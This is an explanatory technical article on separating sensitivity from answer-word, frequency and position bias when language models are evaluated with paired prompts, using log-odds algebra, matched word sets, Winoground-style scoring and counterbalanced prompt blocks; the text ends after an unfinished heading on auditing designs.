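# Controls for answer bias when a language model is compared across paired prompts

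## What paired prompts measure and how answer bias distorts the result

Paired prompts are two inputs to a language model that differ in one small detail and have different correct answers. Evaluators use them to test whether the model's answer depends on that detail. If the answer changes as it should, they usually conclude that the model understood the detail, and if it stays the same, they conclude that the model missed it. Either conclusion can be wrong, because a model may favour one answer word regardless of the prompt, or choose a word based on its frequency or position. Any of these biases can produce a change that looks correct or hide a real one.

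Paired prompts have their roots in the minimal pairs used in linguistics, which are near-identical sentences that differ in a single, targeted way, such as "Mary is sad" and "Mary are sad". *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) explains that comparing such sentences helps control for things unrelated to grammar, such as sentence length and how common the words are. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) describes one benchmark, BLiMP, with 67,000 of these pairs. In this older use, the evaluator checks which of the two sentences the model assigns a higher probability. With paired prompts, the evaluator gives the model each text as a separate prompt and compares the answers.

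### The two keys

Prompt 1 is "The red key opens the safe. The blue key opens the drawer. The key that opens the safe is". Prompt 2 swaps red and blue: "The blue key opens the safe. The red key opens the drawer. The key that opens the safe is". The correct continuation is "red" for prompt 1 and "blue" for prompt 2. These two words are the target answers, written below as A (red) and B (blue). In each prompt, the other colour is a distractor, a wrong answer that the model might give.

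A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes an internal state for every position in the prompt and generates its answer from the state at the last position (Laubrock 2026, *Represented but misread*). In the keys example, the last position is the word "is". There the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given everything before it, and the probability of an answer is the probability assigned to that word. A word can have several written forms ("red", "Red", "red" with a space in front), each with its own probability. To handle this, Katz keeps the format constant and puts a space before the answer where ordinary text would have one.

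Suppose that after prompt 1 the model gives "red" a probability of 0.60 and "blue" 0.03. The ratio is 20 to 1, and its natural logarithm, about 3, is the log-odds of red over blue. The log-odds are zero when the two words are equally probable, positive when red is more probable and negative when blue is. Taking the logarithm makes the scale symmetric, which *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* (Kornbrot, 2005) illustrates with small numbers. Favouring A twice as much as B gives a ratio of 2, which is 1 away from neutral, while favouring B twice as much as A gives 0.5, which looks only half as far away. The logarithms are +0.69 and −0.69. The other 0.37 of the probability, spread over words such as "the" or "made", does not affect the log-odds, so a model that hardly ever names a colour can still have log-odds of 3.

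### Three sources of bias

One kind of answer bias is a standing preference for a particular word. If "red" is the likelier word after almost any text about keys, the model answers "red" to both prompts, which is right for prompt 1 and wrong for prompt 2. Such preferences can be strong. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool in a given situation was a wise choice, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. They then reversed the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so a model with a steady opinion should switch its answer word. Four of the 16 models they tested this way, three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, answered No to both wordings.

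A model's bias toward one answer may not carry over from one test to another. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) asked GPT-4.1 about the order of people in a line. When the prompts used "left" and "right", the model answered "yes" to 78% of the questions, although half of the correct answers were "no". Its accuracy rose from 70.9% to 93.1% when the prompts described the same orderings with "in front of" and "behind". Measuring the bias toward "yes" with one vocabulary and subtracting it from results with the other would correct for the wrong amount.

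Word counts can also distort the result. The two key prompts each contain "red" once and "blue" once, so a model can't find the answer by counting colours. If the first sentence were instead "The red key, a small red key, opens the safe", and the colours were exchanged throughout for prompt 2, the correct colour would occur twice in each prompt and the distractor once. A model that names the more frequent colour would then get both prompts right without connecting a key to a lock.

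Position can also distort the result. In both original prompts the correct colour comes first, so a rule of "name the first colour" scores two out of two and a rule of "name the last colour" scores zero, though neither rule uses the word "safe".

Rules like these are shortcuts that let a model answer without using the information being tested. Models take them even when they have better information. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, a 2025 study of how models compare two entities by a numerical attribute, found that "numerical accuracy" could be well above the accuracy of the comparisons.

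The models often picked the wrong entity even when the figures they gave for the two entities implied the right answer. A wrong answer about the keys is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to register which key opens what.

### Splitting the two log-odds

Write s1 for the log-odds of red over blue on prompt 1, and s2 for the log-odds of red over blue on prompt 2. It is the same ratio both times, red over blue, even though blue is the right answer to prompt 2. Now suppose two things act on these numbers. The sentences about the keys push the log-odds towards the correct colour by an amount d, which means up on prompt 1 and down on prompt 2. A bias b pushes towards red on both. Then

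s1 = b + d

s2 = b − d

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2d, and adding them gives 2b. So

sensitivity = (s1 − s2) / 2

bias = (s1 + s2) / 2

Suppose the log-odds of "red" are s1 = 3 on prompt 1 and s2 = 1 on prompt 2, where the colours are swapped. Both are above zero, so a model that always gives its more probable answer says "red" twice and gets prompt 2 wrong. Swapping the colours reduced the odds of "red" from about 20 to 1 to under 3 to 1, but the answers alone don't show this. The sensitivity is 1 and the bias is 2. Without the bias, the log-odds would be +1 and −1, and both answers would be correct. A model with s1 = 2 and s2 = 2 also says "red" twice and has a bias of 2, but its sensitivity is zero. Removing its bias would make both log-odds zero, so it would favour neither answer.

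Both answers are correct only when sensitivity is larger than the magnitude of the bias. If the bias is larger in magnitude than the sensitivity, the model gives the same word twice. A negative sensitivity means that the log-odds move the wrong way, as they would under the rule "name the latest colour". Laubrock notes that a bias that shifts every judgment equally cannot reverse their order, so a negative sensitivity suggests that the model uses evidence backwards. He found such reversals when he asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI.

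The arithmetic comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well an observer tells two stimuli apart from how readily the observer gives one of the responses. The formula above is the same as the one for sensitivity in Kornbrot's account of choice theory, which is half the difference between the log-odds of saying "A" when A is right and the log-odds of saying "A" when B is right. Her measure of bias is a likelihood ratio, so it is not interchangeable with the bias figure used here. Psychologists have to estimate the probabilities from many trials, but an evaluator with access to a language model's probabilities can read them directly for a single prompt.

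Dong and colleagues apply the same split to pairs of questions about one tool in two states. For each question, they take the gap between the model's raw scores for Yes and No. The difference between the two gaps reflects sensitivity, and their sum reflects the tendency to say Yes or No. On QuestBench, which tests whether a model already has enough information to answer, Qwen3-8B said No to both questions in 187 of 288 pairs. But in 92% of all the pairs, it gave the higher Yes score to the question where acting was right. Even if every wrongly ordered pair were among those 187, the model would still have ranked the two questions correctly in about 160 of them.

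Pasternak corrects for answer bias in the scoring. He asks a model which of two sentences, labelled A and B, suits a context better, runs each item in both orders, and adds the log-probabilities of the two correct answers. The item counts as right if this sum exceeds the sum for the two wrong answers. This is equivalent to testing whether s1 is larger than s2, so a constant bias toward the letter A cancels out. The model with log-odds of 3 and 1 passes by this standard but fails if it is scored on the answers it actually gives. Neither result is wrong, but if a report doesn't specify which standard "correct" refers to, readers can't tell a biased model from an insensitive one.

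The bias term also includes every influence that pushes the answers to both prompts in the same direction, so it is less specific than its name suggests. Dong and colleagues could separate some of these influences because they had reversed versions of the questions. A reluctance to recommend the tool makes "Yes" less likely under one wording and more likely under the other, while a preference for the word "No" makes "Yes" less likely under both. For the four models that kept answering "No", nearly all of the apparent caution was a preference for the word. The other twelve were still cautious after the researchers removed the effect of word preference.

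### When the bias is not equal

All of this assumes that the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds on both prompts. Evaluators often make this assumption without much comment. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), for example, has a model choose between two words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", in four versions of a prompt. The versions vary the order of two text blocks and which word the newer block recommends. The average of the four log-probability differences serves as the model's baseline preference for one word, and it cancels from the other effects because it is assumed to be equal in all four versions.

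The sums and differences can be computed whether or not the assumption holds, but their interpretation depends on it. If the bias towards red is b1 on prompt 1 and b2 on prompt 2, the half-difference is d + (b1 − b2)/2, and the second term comes only from the change in bias. A model that does not respond to which key opens the safe, but has a bias of 3 on prompt 1 and 1 on prompt 2, produces exactly the log-odds of the worked example and an apparent sensitivity of 1.

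Red comes first in prompt 1 and second in prompt 2, so a preference for the first colour favours red in prompt 1 and the other colour in prompt 2. The calculation counts all of this preference as sensitivity. It does the same with a preference for the more frequent colour when that colour is the correct answer in each prompt. If both prompts instead include a fixed sentence such as "The walls are red" that makes red the more frequent colour in both, the calculation counts this preference as bias. The decomposition therefore separates a constant preference for an answer word from sensitivity, but it separates preferences based on word count or position only when the pair holds counts and positions constant.

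*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly cautions that showing options in balanced orders may not cancel the effects of context on a particular answer, or interactions between an option's content and its position. If these effects are small, they cause only limited error. On the keys, if the bias on each prompt is within 0.3 of a common value, the sensitivity estimate is off by at most 0.3, so an estimate of 1 still means that the model responded to something besides the uneven bias.

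Correcting with an average over many items may leave bias in individual items. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examined PriDe, a method that estimates a model's general preference for each option letter and divides it out. Some answers still changed when the options were reordered. This may be because individual items have their own preferences, which an average doesn't capture, though the study does not separate this from estimation error. The paper also shows that reversing the order of four options exactly cancels a preference that drifts steadily from A to D, because an option that gains in one order loses in the other. Reversal does not remove a preference for the outer letters A and D over the inner ones, because an option on an outer letter stays on an outer letter.

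Kornbrot's test of the assumption is to change the incentive to give one answer, hold the stimuli constant, and check whether sensitivity stays the same. Laubrock instead changed the expectation, by stating in the prompt what share of the texts came from an AI. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, shifted their log-odds by less than the stated change in the odds, and most of their post-trained versions shifted theirs by more. A remark in the prompt therefore changes the bias, and by different amounts in different models. For sensitivity, Dong and colleagues trained four models to say Yes more readily and found no significant change on their own questions. On QuestBench, however, the standard estimate of sensitivity for Qwen3-8B rose by 0.72, while a measure that depends only on how the model ranks the questions hardly changed. They attribute the rise to the standard estimate,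 which assumes that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of question. The assumption seems good enough for a first reading but not accurate enough to establish a small effect by itself.

### Why single-prompt accuracy misleads

Single-prompt accuracy, the count of right answers, doesn't show how a model's answers differ between the two prompts in a pair, which is what paired prompts are meant to measure. It is still the obvious measure for the many evaluators who have only the model's answers.

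A policy that ignores the difference between the prompts outputs "red" with some probability p and "blue" otherwise, sampling each answer independently. If "red" is correct on prompt 1 and "blue" on prompt 2, the policy is right with probability p on the first and 1 − p on the second. Its expected accuracy across the pair is therefore 50% for any p, whether it always outputs "red" (p = 1) or picks between the two answers with equal probability (p = 0.5).

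The same policy scores much lower on pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which both answers are correct. To get a pair right, it has to answer "red" to prompt 1 and "blue" to prompt 2, which happens with probability p(1 − p). This equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so its maximum is 25%, reached only at p = 0.5. It is 9% at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 1. At p = 0.78, the rate at which GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to the left/right questions, it would be about 17%. If p varies from item to item, the maximum is still 25%, since no single item can exceed it.

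An evaluator can detect a fixed answer by reporting the results for each order separately. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) tested pairs of sentences in both orders, where one sentence in each pair expressed a stereotype. Qwen3.5-9B answered "true" in both orders, so its score for preferring the stereotype was 1.00 when that sentence came first and 0.00 when it came second. The average of 0.50 would suggest an absence of prejudice, even though the model had given the same answer to essentially every prompt.

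*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) uses pairs of dialogues that share two candidate values, such as two choices for a booking, and differ only in a final cue that determines which value is valid. A pair counts as correct only if the model answers both dialogues correctly, so a model that chose the same value both times would be right on half of the dialogues but none of the pairs. Pair accuracy ranged from 2.7% for Qwen-7B-IT to 72.1% for Llama-70B-IT.

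Mean accuracy equals the share of pairs with both answers right plus half the share with exactly one right, which explains the gap between the two measures. Jiang and Zhai state this identity for pairs of rewordings that have the same correct answer, where a model that always answers "yes" looks consistent. When the correct answers differ, a model that always gives the same answer gets exactly one right in every pair, for a mean accuracy of 50%.

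Pair accuracy can also miss a model's response to a change in the prompt. The model with log-odds of 3 and 1 responds to the exchange of colours but scores zero, while random guessing with no preference scores 25% on average. A figure as low as 2.7% is therefore hard to explain by ignorance alone. A strong bias towards one of the values would explain it, and so would a tendency to follow the cue in the wrong direction.

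It helps to count the four possible answer patterns separately: both right, both reversed, A twice, and B twice. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) did so for models that judged a true and a false claim about the same image. When the researchers swapped the hints that came with the claims, 29 of Qwen3's 96 pairs went from both correct to No twice, and none went the other way. Accuracy alone would have shown only a drop, but the patterns show that the model had begun to reject true claims along with the false ones. Log-odds are needed to tell whether that reflects a stronger bias towards "No" or a weaker response to the image.

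No one control covers all three sources of bias, and the table gives the ones that bear on each.

| Source of bias | What it looks like on the keys | Controls that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing preference for an answer word | "Red" to both prompts | Swap pair scored by log-odds; content-free input (a filler such as "N/A" in place of the sentences about the keys) |
| Word counts | The colour that occurs more often | Matched bag of words (both prompts contain the same words equally often); shuffled-input baseline (the same words in random order) |
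| Word positions | The first colour, or the latest | Identical distractor positions; counterbalancing (each item in every relevant order) |

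## Making both prompts from the same words

The usual way to give two prompts the same bag of words is to write one and swap its two target answers to make the other, which leaves every word count unchanged. The prompts about the two keys already match in this way. Each contains 19 words: "the" six times, "key" and "opens" three times each, "safe" twice, and "drawer", "red", "blue", "that" and "is" once each.

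### Building the pair

1. Choose two target answers that the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits into the same number of tokens. If "red" is one token and "turquoise" is three, the words "opens the safe" stand two places later in one prompt than in the other, and the log-odds compare a single probability with a product of three.
2. Exchange the two words wherever they occur and change nothing else.
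3. Count every word in both prompts, including the small ones. "Use an amber key for the safe and the blue key for the drawer" becomes "Use a blue key for the safe and the amber key for the drawer". The colours match, but "an" has turned into "a".
4. Count again after tokenization. "Red keys open the safe. The drawer takes blue keys." passes a word count that ignores capitals, but "Red" at the start of a sentence is usually a different token from "red" in the middle of one.
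5. Check that both versions read equally naturally. People can compare the two texts, and so can the evaluator, using the probability that a language model assigns to each whole text. A gold key for a safe and a plastic key for a drawer sound more natural than the reverse, while red and blue keys could open either.

Suitable words of equal token length aren't always available. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents*, had to compare phrases of different lengths, so they averaged the log-probability over each phrase's tokens. This removes the automatic penalty on longer answers, but it inflates the average for a long word whose last tokens are easy to predict. They also warn that texts with equal word counts may have unequal token counts, which is why the fourth step is separate from the third.

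Strict matching can rule out many prompt pairs. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, began with 190 pairs of contexts for words with two unrelated meanings, such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". For one experiment they required identical tokenization, the same token positions and clearly different predictions for the next word, which left 66 to 86 pairs, depending on the model. With looser requirements on the predictions and none on position, 156 to 167 pairs remained. They validated the pairs separately for each model because tokenizers differ. To compare models, an evaluator should score them all on the pairs that pass for every model, or the scores will come from different tests.

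### What the match guarantees

Call a rule order-blind if its answer depends only on which tokens a prompt contains and how often. Write x1 and x2 for the two prompts and n(x) for the token counts of prompt x. An order-blind rule is then some function f of n(x), and for a matched pair

n(x1) = n(x2), so f(n(x1)) = f(n(x2))

The rule gives the same answer to both prompts. The correct answers are A for x1 and B for x2, so it gets at most one of them right, and its pair accuracy is zero. This holds however complicated f is. The rule may give every word its own weight, depend on combinations such as "safe" together with "red", or be learned from billions of documents. The result also holds if the rule reads the final question in order and treats only the earlier sentences as a bag, because the question is identical in both prompts.

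The same argument applies to log-odds. An order-blind rule has s1 = s2, so its sensitivity, (s1 − s2)/2, is zero, and any preference it has for one colour is bias.

A rule that ignores word order but samples its answers can get a pair right by luck, but its expected pair accuracy is at most 25%, the ceiling for any policy that ignores the difference between the prompts. If a model always outputs its most probable answer, one correct pair shows that word order affected its answers on that pair. If the model samples, the evaluator needs a pair accuracy reliably above 25% over many pairs to show that word order affected its answers.

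This control works only if both prompts contain exactly the same words. In the amber example, only one prompt contains "an", so the rule "say amber if the prompt contains 'an', otherwise say blue" gets both prompts right while ignoring word order.

### What the match leaves open

The conclusion that word order affected the answer is fairly weak, since a model can use order without working out which key opens what. The rule "answer with the first colour mentioned" still solves both keys prompts, because the correct colour comes first in each. The rule would fail on both if the question asked about the drawer, or if the evaluator reversed the two sentences, so prompts made from the same words need a separate control for position.

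Neighbouring words can also reveal the answer. Exchanging the colours in "Red safe key, blue drawer key. The safe key is" gives a second prompt with the same word counts. But "red safe" occurs only in the first prompt and "blue safe" only in the second, so a rule that returns the colour directly before "safe" answers both correctly.

The original keys prompts don't have this weakness. Both colours come between "The" and "key", so swapping them doesn't change the count of any pair of neighbouring words. For example, both prompts contain "red key" once and "blue key" once. The proof above therefore also covers any rule that uses only the counts of neighbouring pairs. An evaluator can get the same result with other prompts by putting the same word before both targets and the same word after both. The proof doesn't extend to counts of three-word runs, because "safe. The blue" occurs in prompt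 1 but not in prompt 2.

The third gap is plausibility. Suppose the keys are gold and plastic, and a model favours "gold" on both prompts because safes are more likely to have gold keys. This counts as bias, so it loses the model a correct answer instead of adding one. The model may also follow the natural text more closely than the odd one. If the sentences shift the log-odds by d1 on the natural prompt and by d2 on the other, then s1 = b + d1 and s2 = b − d2. Half the difference is the average of d1 and d2, which is still a fair estimate of average sensitivity. Half the sum is b + (d1 − d2)/2, so the estimate of bias now includes half the difference between the two texts' effects on the model.

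Differences in plausibility distort results far more when the two arrangements are the answers rather than the prompts. A model choosing between a natural sentence and an odd one may choose correctly by plausibility alone. Tests that match captions to images include cases with and without this problem.

### Winoground and its three scores

The best-known test built on a matched bag of words comes from Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions, and the captions use the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". Four expert annotators wrote the captions and found the photographs. The model gives every combination of caption C and image I a score s(C, I) for how well they fit. With C0 belonging to I0 and C1 to I1, an example counts as correct under these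 conditions:

- Text score: s(C0, I0) > s(C1, I0) and s(C1, I1) > s(C0, I1). The model picks the right caption for each image.
- Image score: s(C0, I0) > s(C0, I1) and s(C1, I1) > s(C1, I0). The model picks the right image for each caption.
- Group score: all four inequalities hold.

The image score is pair accuracy with the two captions as prompts and the two images as target answers. A model that ignores word order gives C0 and C1 the same score on any image. If it scores I0 above I1 for one caption, it does the same for the other, so its image score is zero. Its text score is also zero, because the two captions always tie.

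The chance levels follow from treating the four scores as random numbers. The text score and the image score each require two comparisons to come out right. The two comparisons share no numbers and each has a probability of one half, so chance is 25%. The group score requires both correct combinations to rank above both incorrect ones. Four numbers have six possible top pairs, and only one is the correct pair, so chance is 1/6, or 16.67%.

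| Score | Chance | Crowdworkers | Best model in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 25% | 89.5% | 38.0% |
| Image | 25% | 88.5% | 20.5% |
| Group | 16.67% | 85.5% | 14.5% |

No model reached chance on the image or group score, so the models must have had preferences that lowered their scores. Thrush and colleagues point to the examples whose two images come from the same photo series. Most models had a group score of 0% on these examples, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models always chose one image regardless of the caption, or one caption regardless of the image.

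Winoground's rules allowed paired captions that share only parts of words, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". A rule that ignores word order can tell those two apart by counting words. That pair belongs to a group of 26 examples on which CLIP, a widely used image-text model, had a text score of 80.8%, compared with 30.8% on the whole set. Crowdworkers scored 76.9% on the same 26. The group is small and also contains unusually short captions, so the difference in words is only one possible reason for CLIP's higher score.

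Some examples are hard for reasons other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 12.5% of the examples had unusual text, some of it close to ungrammatical, and 19.5% required complex reasoning. A model may fail these examples and still be sensitive to word order in others.

By late 2025 the published results were much higher. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) gives the previous best group score as 58.75, reached with GPT-4V, extra steps and tuned prompts. With the paper's own method, SimpleMatch, GPT-4.1 scores above the human 85.5, but the paper also introduces a new group score, so the comparison may not be like for like. The human score is also a low standard, because Thrush and colleagues showed their crowdworkers one image and one caption at a time, and expected substantially higher scores from people who could see all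 four items together.

Researchers still use the test for smaller models. *BEiTScore* (2026) applies the three original scores to compare programs that rate image captions. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, lists the test's small size, narrow range of subjects and lack of partial credit as known limits. With 400 examples, each example counts for a quarter of a percentage point, and a gap of two or three points between models could easily be due to chance.

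### When the wrong caption reads badly

Winoground uses each caption once as the right answer and once as the wrong one. Three larger tests, ARO, CREPE and VL-CheckList, have a single image per item, and the same caption is always correct. Programs made the wrong captions by replacing a word, swapping two words or shuffling the sentence. One wrong caption in ARO is "The grass is eating the horse."

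Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tried to solve these tests without the images. They used Vera, a model that estimates how plausible a statement is, and a second model that checks grammar, and in each case picked the caption with the higher score. This method beat all 17 CLIP models in their comparison on 9 of 10 tasks. A high score on those tasks is therefore not evidence that a model connected the words to the picture. Using the same words in both captions doesn't prevent this problem, because captions made by exchanging or shuffling words already contain the same words as the originals.

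Choosing the more natural caption regardless of the image fails on Winoground, which Hsieh and colleagues did not include in this analysis. A model that does this picks the same caption for both images, is right once, and gets a text score of zero for that example. A strong preference for one caption could still hide a real response to the images, but it can't by itself produce a correct example.

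Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement test in three stages. First, ChatGPT wrote wrong captions under instructions to keep them fluent and sensible. People then removed those that still described the image. Finally, the researchers balanced out the remaining differences in plausibility. For each item, they subtracted the wrong caption's score from the right caption's, once with Vera and once with the grammar model. They placed the items on a grid, with the Vera gap on one axis and the grammar gap on the other, and paired each cell with the one opposite it through zero. They then dropped items at random from the fuller cell of each pair until both cells held the same number. As a result, for every item where the right caption scored higher, there was another where it scored lower by about as much. Vera's accuracy on the balanced test was between 49.2% and 49.6%, and the grammar model's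 was 50.0%.

An evaluator can do the same for text prompts whose answers are arrangements of the same words, using the scores from the fifth step above. The method balances the set as a whole but not each item, and it removes only the differences that someone thought to measure. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their test may contain other giveaways.

Other researchers had trained CLIP to reject wrong captions made by a program. Hsieh and colleagues trained a version this way on captions with two words exchanged. It scored 94.5% on new captions made the same way, against 68.8% for a version with ordinary extra training. On the exchanged captions in their own corrected test, the two versions scored 76.2% and 70.8%, with humans at 99.5% and chance at 50%. The gain therefore shrank from about 26 points to about 5. They attribute the lost points to the model having learned how program-made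 captions read.

### When an exact exchange is impossible

Prompts can also be built from the same letters, but the order of the letters still differs, which can change whether they spell a word the model knows. *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can read words hidden in generated pictures as faint changes in brightness. A model might make out two or three letters and fill in a word it knows. To measure this, the researchers replaced 25 real words with exact anagrams in the same font and rendering, and made 1,500 pictures of each kind. Accuracy fell by 23.2 to 34.8 percentage points across four methods of reading the pictures.

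Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that familiar words are easier to recover. But they can't attribute the whole drop to familiarity, they note, because the anagrams also changed the spatial arrangement of the letters. Any control that reorders its material has this problem. Pairs of anagrams that are both real words, such as "star" and "rats", would give some idea of how much arrangement alone matters, although one word may be more common than the other.

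Other experiments test the effect of how often a word occurs, so they cannot match its count across prompts. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B written instructions for tasks in a simulated household. They varied how often the instructions mentioned an object, such as a microwave, involved in an action the model could not take at that moment. More mentions raised the model's preference for the impossible action. To test whether the word itself was responsible, they made two separate replacements in instructions with eight mentions. In one, they replaced "microwave" with a neutral word. In the other, they kept "microwave" and replaced an unrelated word that occurred equally often. The first replacement reduced the preference substantially and the second hardly changed it, which points to the word itself rather than the editing as the cause.

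The second replacement needed a word with the right frequency and no overlap in meaning with the task or either action. Yang and colleagues found one for 128 of their 165 situations. Their averages for the original text and the first replacement cover all 165, so they caution that the comparison is not fully paired. If the preference was unusually strong or weak in the 37 missing situations, the averages would differ even if the replacement had no effect. It is safer to compute all three averages on the same 128 situations and report how the other 37 differ.

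Constrained matching handles a different obstacle, where no single pair matches exactly but a whole set can. The clearest recent example concerns training data and not prompts. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, trained a small model on 5,664 prompts, each with a one-word answer chosen by another model, the teacher. They wanted to know whether the benefit came from which word went with which prompt or merely from the words. Their control dealt the same answers out again under these conditions:

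- Every answer word occurs exactly as often as before, and a prompt can receive only one of the two words it originally offered.
- At each level of difficulty, the answers disagree with the original, untrained model equally often.
- Half of the prompts keep the teacher's answer and half get the other word.

Without the last condition, a solver could return the original data, which satisfies the other two. The conditions can also conflict, and then no assignment exists. Zhang and colleagues wrote the conditions as an integer program, a set of equations whose unknowns can only be 0 or 1, and a solver found an assignment in seconds. The model trained on the true pairs solved 51.2% of a set of programming problems and the control solved 45.9%, a difference that word frequencies cannot explain.

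The amber and blue keys are a small example of the same method applied to paired prompts. Each prompt below ends with "The key for the safe is".

| Pair | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use an amber key for the safe and the blue key for the drawer. | Amber |
| 1 | Use a blue key for the safe and the amber key for the drawer. | Blue |
| 2 | Use the blue key for the safe and an amber key for the drawer. | Blue |
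| 2 | Use the amber key for the safe and a blue key for the drawer. | Amber |

The two prompts in each pair don't use exactly the same words, but across both pairs, each word occurs as often where amber is correct as where blue is correct. For example, "an" occurs once in each case. A model that follows the rule "say amber if the prompt contains 'an'" therefore gets both prompts of pair 1 right and both prompts of pair 2 wrong.

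Its pair accuracy is 50%, so matching over a set no longer guarantees zero. A weaker guarantee holds for rules that add up a fixed weight for each word. Let s(x) be the sum of the weights of all the words in prompt x. If every word occurs equally often across the amber prompts and across the blue ones, s(x) has the same total for both groups, and the average of (s1 − s2)/2 over the pairs is zero. The average can be nonzero for rules that respond to combinations of words. With a set-level match, the evaluator should report the average sensitivity and the number of pairs with both answers reversed, since pair accuracy alone would make the "an" rule look twice as good as guessing.

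## Holding distractors and answers in fixed positions

Even when two prompts contain the same words, position can reveal the answer. In the keys example, a model could answer correctly just by naming the first colour. Evaluators can use two controls, which are easy to confuse. The first keeps each distractor in the same position in both prompts of a pair, so that its effect on the answer is common to both. The second, counterbalancing, adds versions with the correct answer in other positions, so that position no longer predicts which answer is correct.

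Counterbalancing is still necessary when the distractors are held in fixed positions. With only two candidate colours, fixing the distractor even creates the imbalance that counterbalancing is meant to remove, because if the wrong colour comes second in both prompts, the right colour has to come first in both.

### Both controls on the keys

Suppose the text also mentions a green key that opens nothing. Each prompt below ends with "The key that opens the safe is".

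| Prompt | Text before the question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | The red key opens the safe. The blue key opens the drawer. The green key is lost. | Red |
| 1b | The blue key opens the safe. The red key opens the drawer. The green key is lost. | Blue |
| 2a | The blue key opens the drawer. The red key opens the safe. The green key is lost. | Red |
| 2b | The red key opens the drawer. The blue key opens the safe. The green key is lost. | Blue |

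The sentence "The green key is lost" is in the same position in every prompt. It may make the model more likely to answer "green", or slightly more likely to answer "red", but the effect should be about equal in both prompts of a pair, so comparing them cancels it. If the sentence came first in 1a and last in 1b, a change in the answer could be due to the change in position.

The rule "name the first colour" still answers both prompts in pair 1 (1a and 1b) correctly. Pair 2 reverses the two sentences about locks, so the same rule gives blue for 2a and red for 2b, both wrong. If the green sentence came first in every prompt, the rule would always give green, which is always wrong. Pair 2 would still be needed, because "name the second colour" would then solve pair 1.

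Over all four prompts, the position rule scores 50%, which is chance. But it also gets half of the pairs right, while a policy that ignores the difference between the prompts can get at most 25% of them right. Pair accuracy pooled over both orders therefore overstates how well a position rule performs. It is safer to score blocks of four prompts, counting a block as correct only if all four answers are correct.

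A policy whose answer depends only on which of the two colours comes first has at most a 1/16 (6.25%) chance of getting such a block entirely right. Suppose it answers "red" with probability u when red comes first and v when blue comes first, and otherwise answers "blue". It then gets 1a right with probability u, 1b with 1 − v, 2a with v and 2b with 1 − u, so it gets the whole block right with probability u(1 − u)v(1 − v). Neither u(1 − u) nor v(1 − v) can exceed 1/4, so their product cannot exceed 1/16.

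### What the four prompts separate

With log-odds, the second pair lets an evaluator measure the position preference as well as cancel it. Write b for the bias towards red, d for the sensitivity to which key opens the safe, and p for the preference for whichever of the two colours comes first. The log-odds of red over blue are then

1a: b + d + p

1b: b − d − p

2a: b + d − p

2b: b − d + p

Any two of these prompts separate only some of the three quantities.

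| Prompts compared | What trades places | Half the difference | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a and 1b | The two colours | d + p | b |
| 1a and 2b | "Safe" and "drawer" | d | b + p |
| 1a and 2a | The two sentences | p | b + d |

The first row is the ordinary swap pair, where a position preference counts as sensitivity. The second row is a useful alternative for an evaluator who can run only two prompts. Exchanging the locks leaves red first and blue second in both prompts, so a preference for the first colour cannot produce two correct answers. That preference ends up in the bias term, where it can't be distinguished from a preference for the word "red". In the third row the correct answer stays the same, so a preference for that word looks like sensitivity, as it does in a test that only reverses the order of two documents.

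Suppose b = 1, d = 0.5 and p = 2. On pair 1 the log-odds are 3.5 and −1.5, so the model gets both prompts right, with an apparent sensitivity of 2.5. On pair 2 the log-odds are −0.5 and 2.5, so it gets both wrong, with an apparent sensitivity of −1.5. The average of the two apparent sensitivities is 0.5, the true value d, and half the difference between them is 2, the position preference p.

The sum for pair 1 minus the sum for pair 2 should be zero. If it isn't, the bias towards red depends on the sentence order. This check won't detect a difference in d between the pairs, which occurs if the model uses the fact about the safe better when it comes later. The average is still a fair estimate of sensitivity in that case, but the estimate of p includes half the difference between the two values of d.

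*Words Speak Louder Than Order* applies the same algebra to two conflicting text blocks and finds a preference for the first block in all ten wordings tested on Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model. The strength of this preference, p, ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. Moving an answer from second place to first multiplies its odds by e to the power 2p, which is about 1.4 for the weakest preference and 5.9 for the strongest. The wordings differed only in their headings and phrasing, and the disagreement between the blocks stayed the same. An evaluator therefore can't measure a position preference on one template and subtract it from results on another.

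Under neutral headings, the position preference was stronger when the two blocks repeated each other word for word than when their wording varied. Sentences in a swap pair also repeat each other almost exactly, which is a reason to expect a noticeable position preference there too. The comparison between identical and varied wording is imperfect because the study averaged the varied blocks over two arrangements but had only one arrangement for the identical blocks. The study also covers only one model and 13 word pairs. In pilot runs that did not exchange the words between roles, a preference for particular words produced a swing of 1.58 that looked like an effect of position. The pilot failed the study's own quality checks, so this figure only roughly indicates how large the error can be.

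### Auditing a design before running a model

An evaluator can find most of these problems on paper, before running a model:

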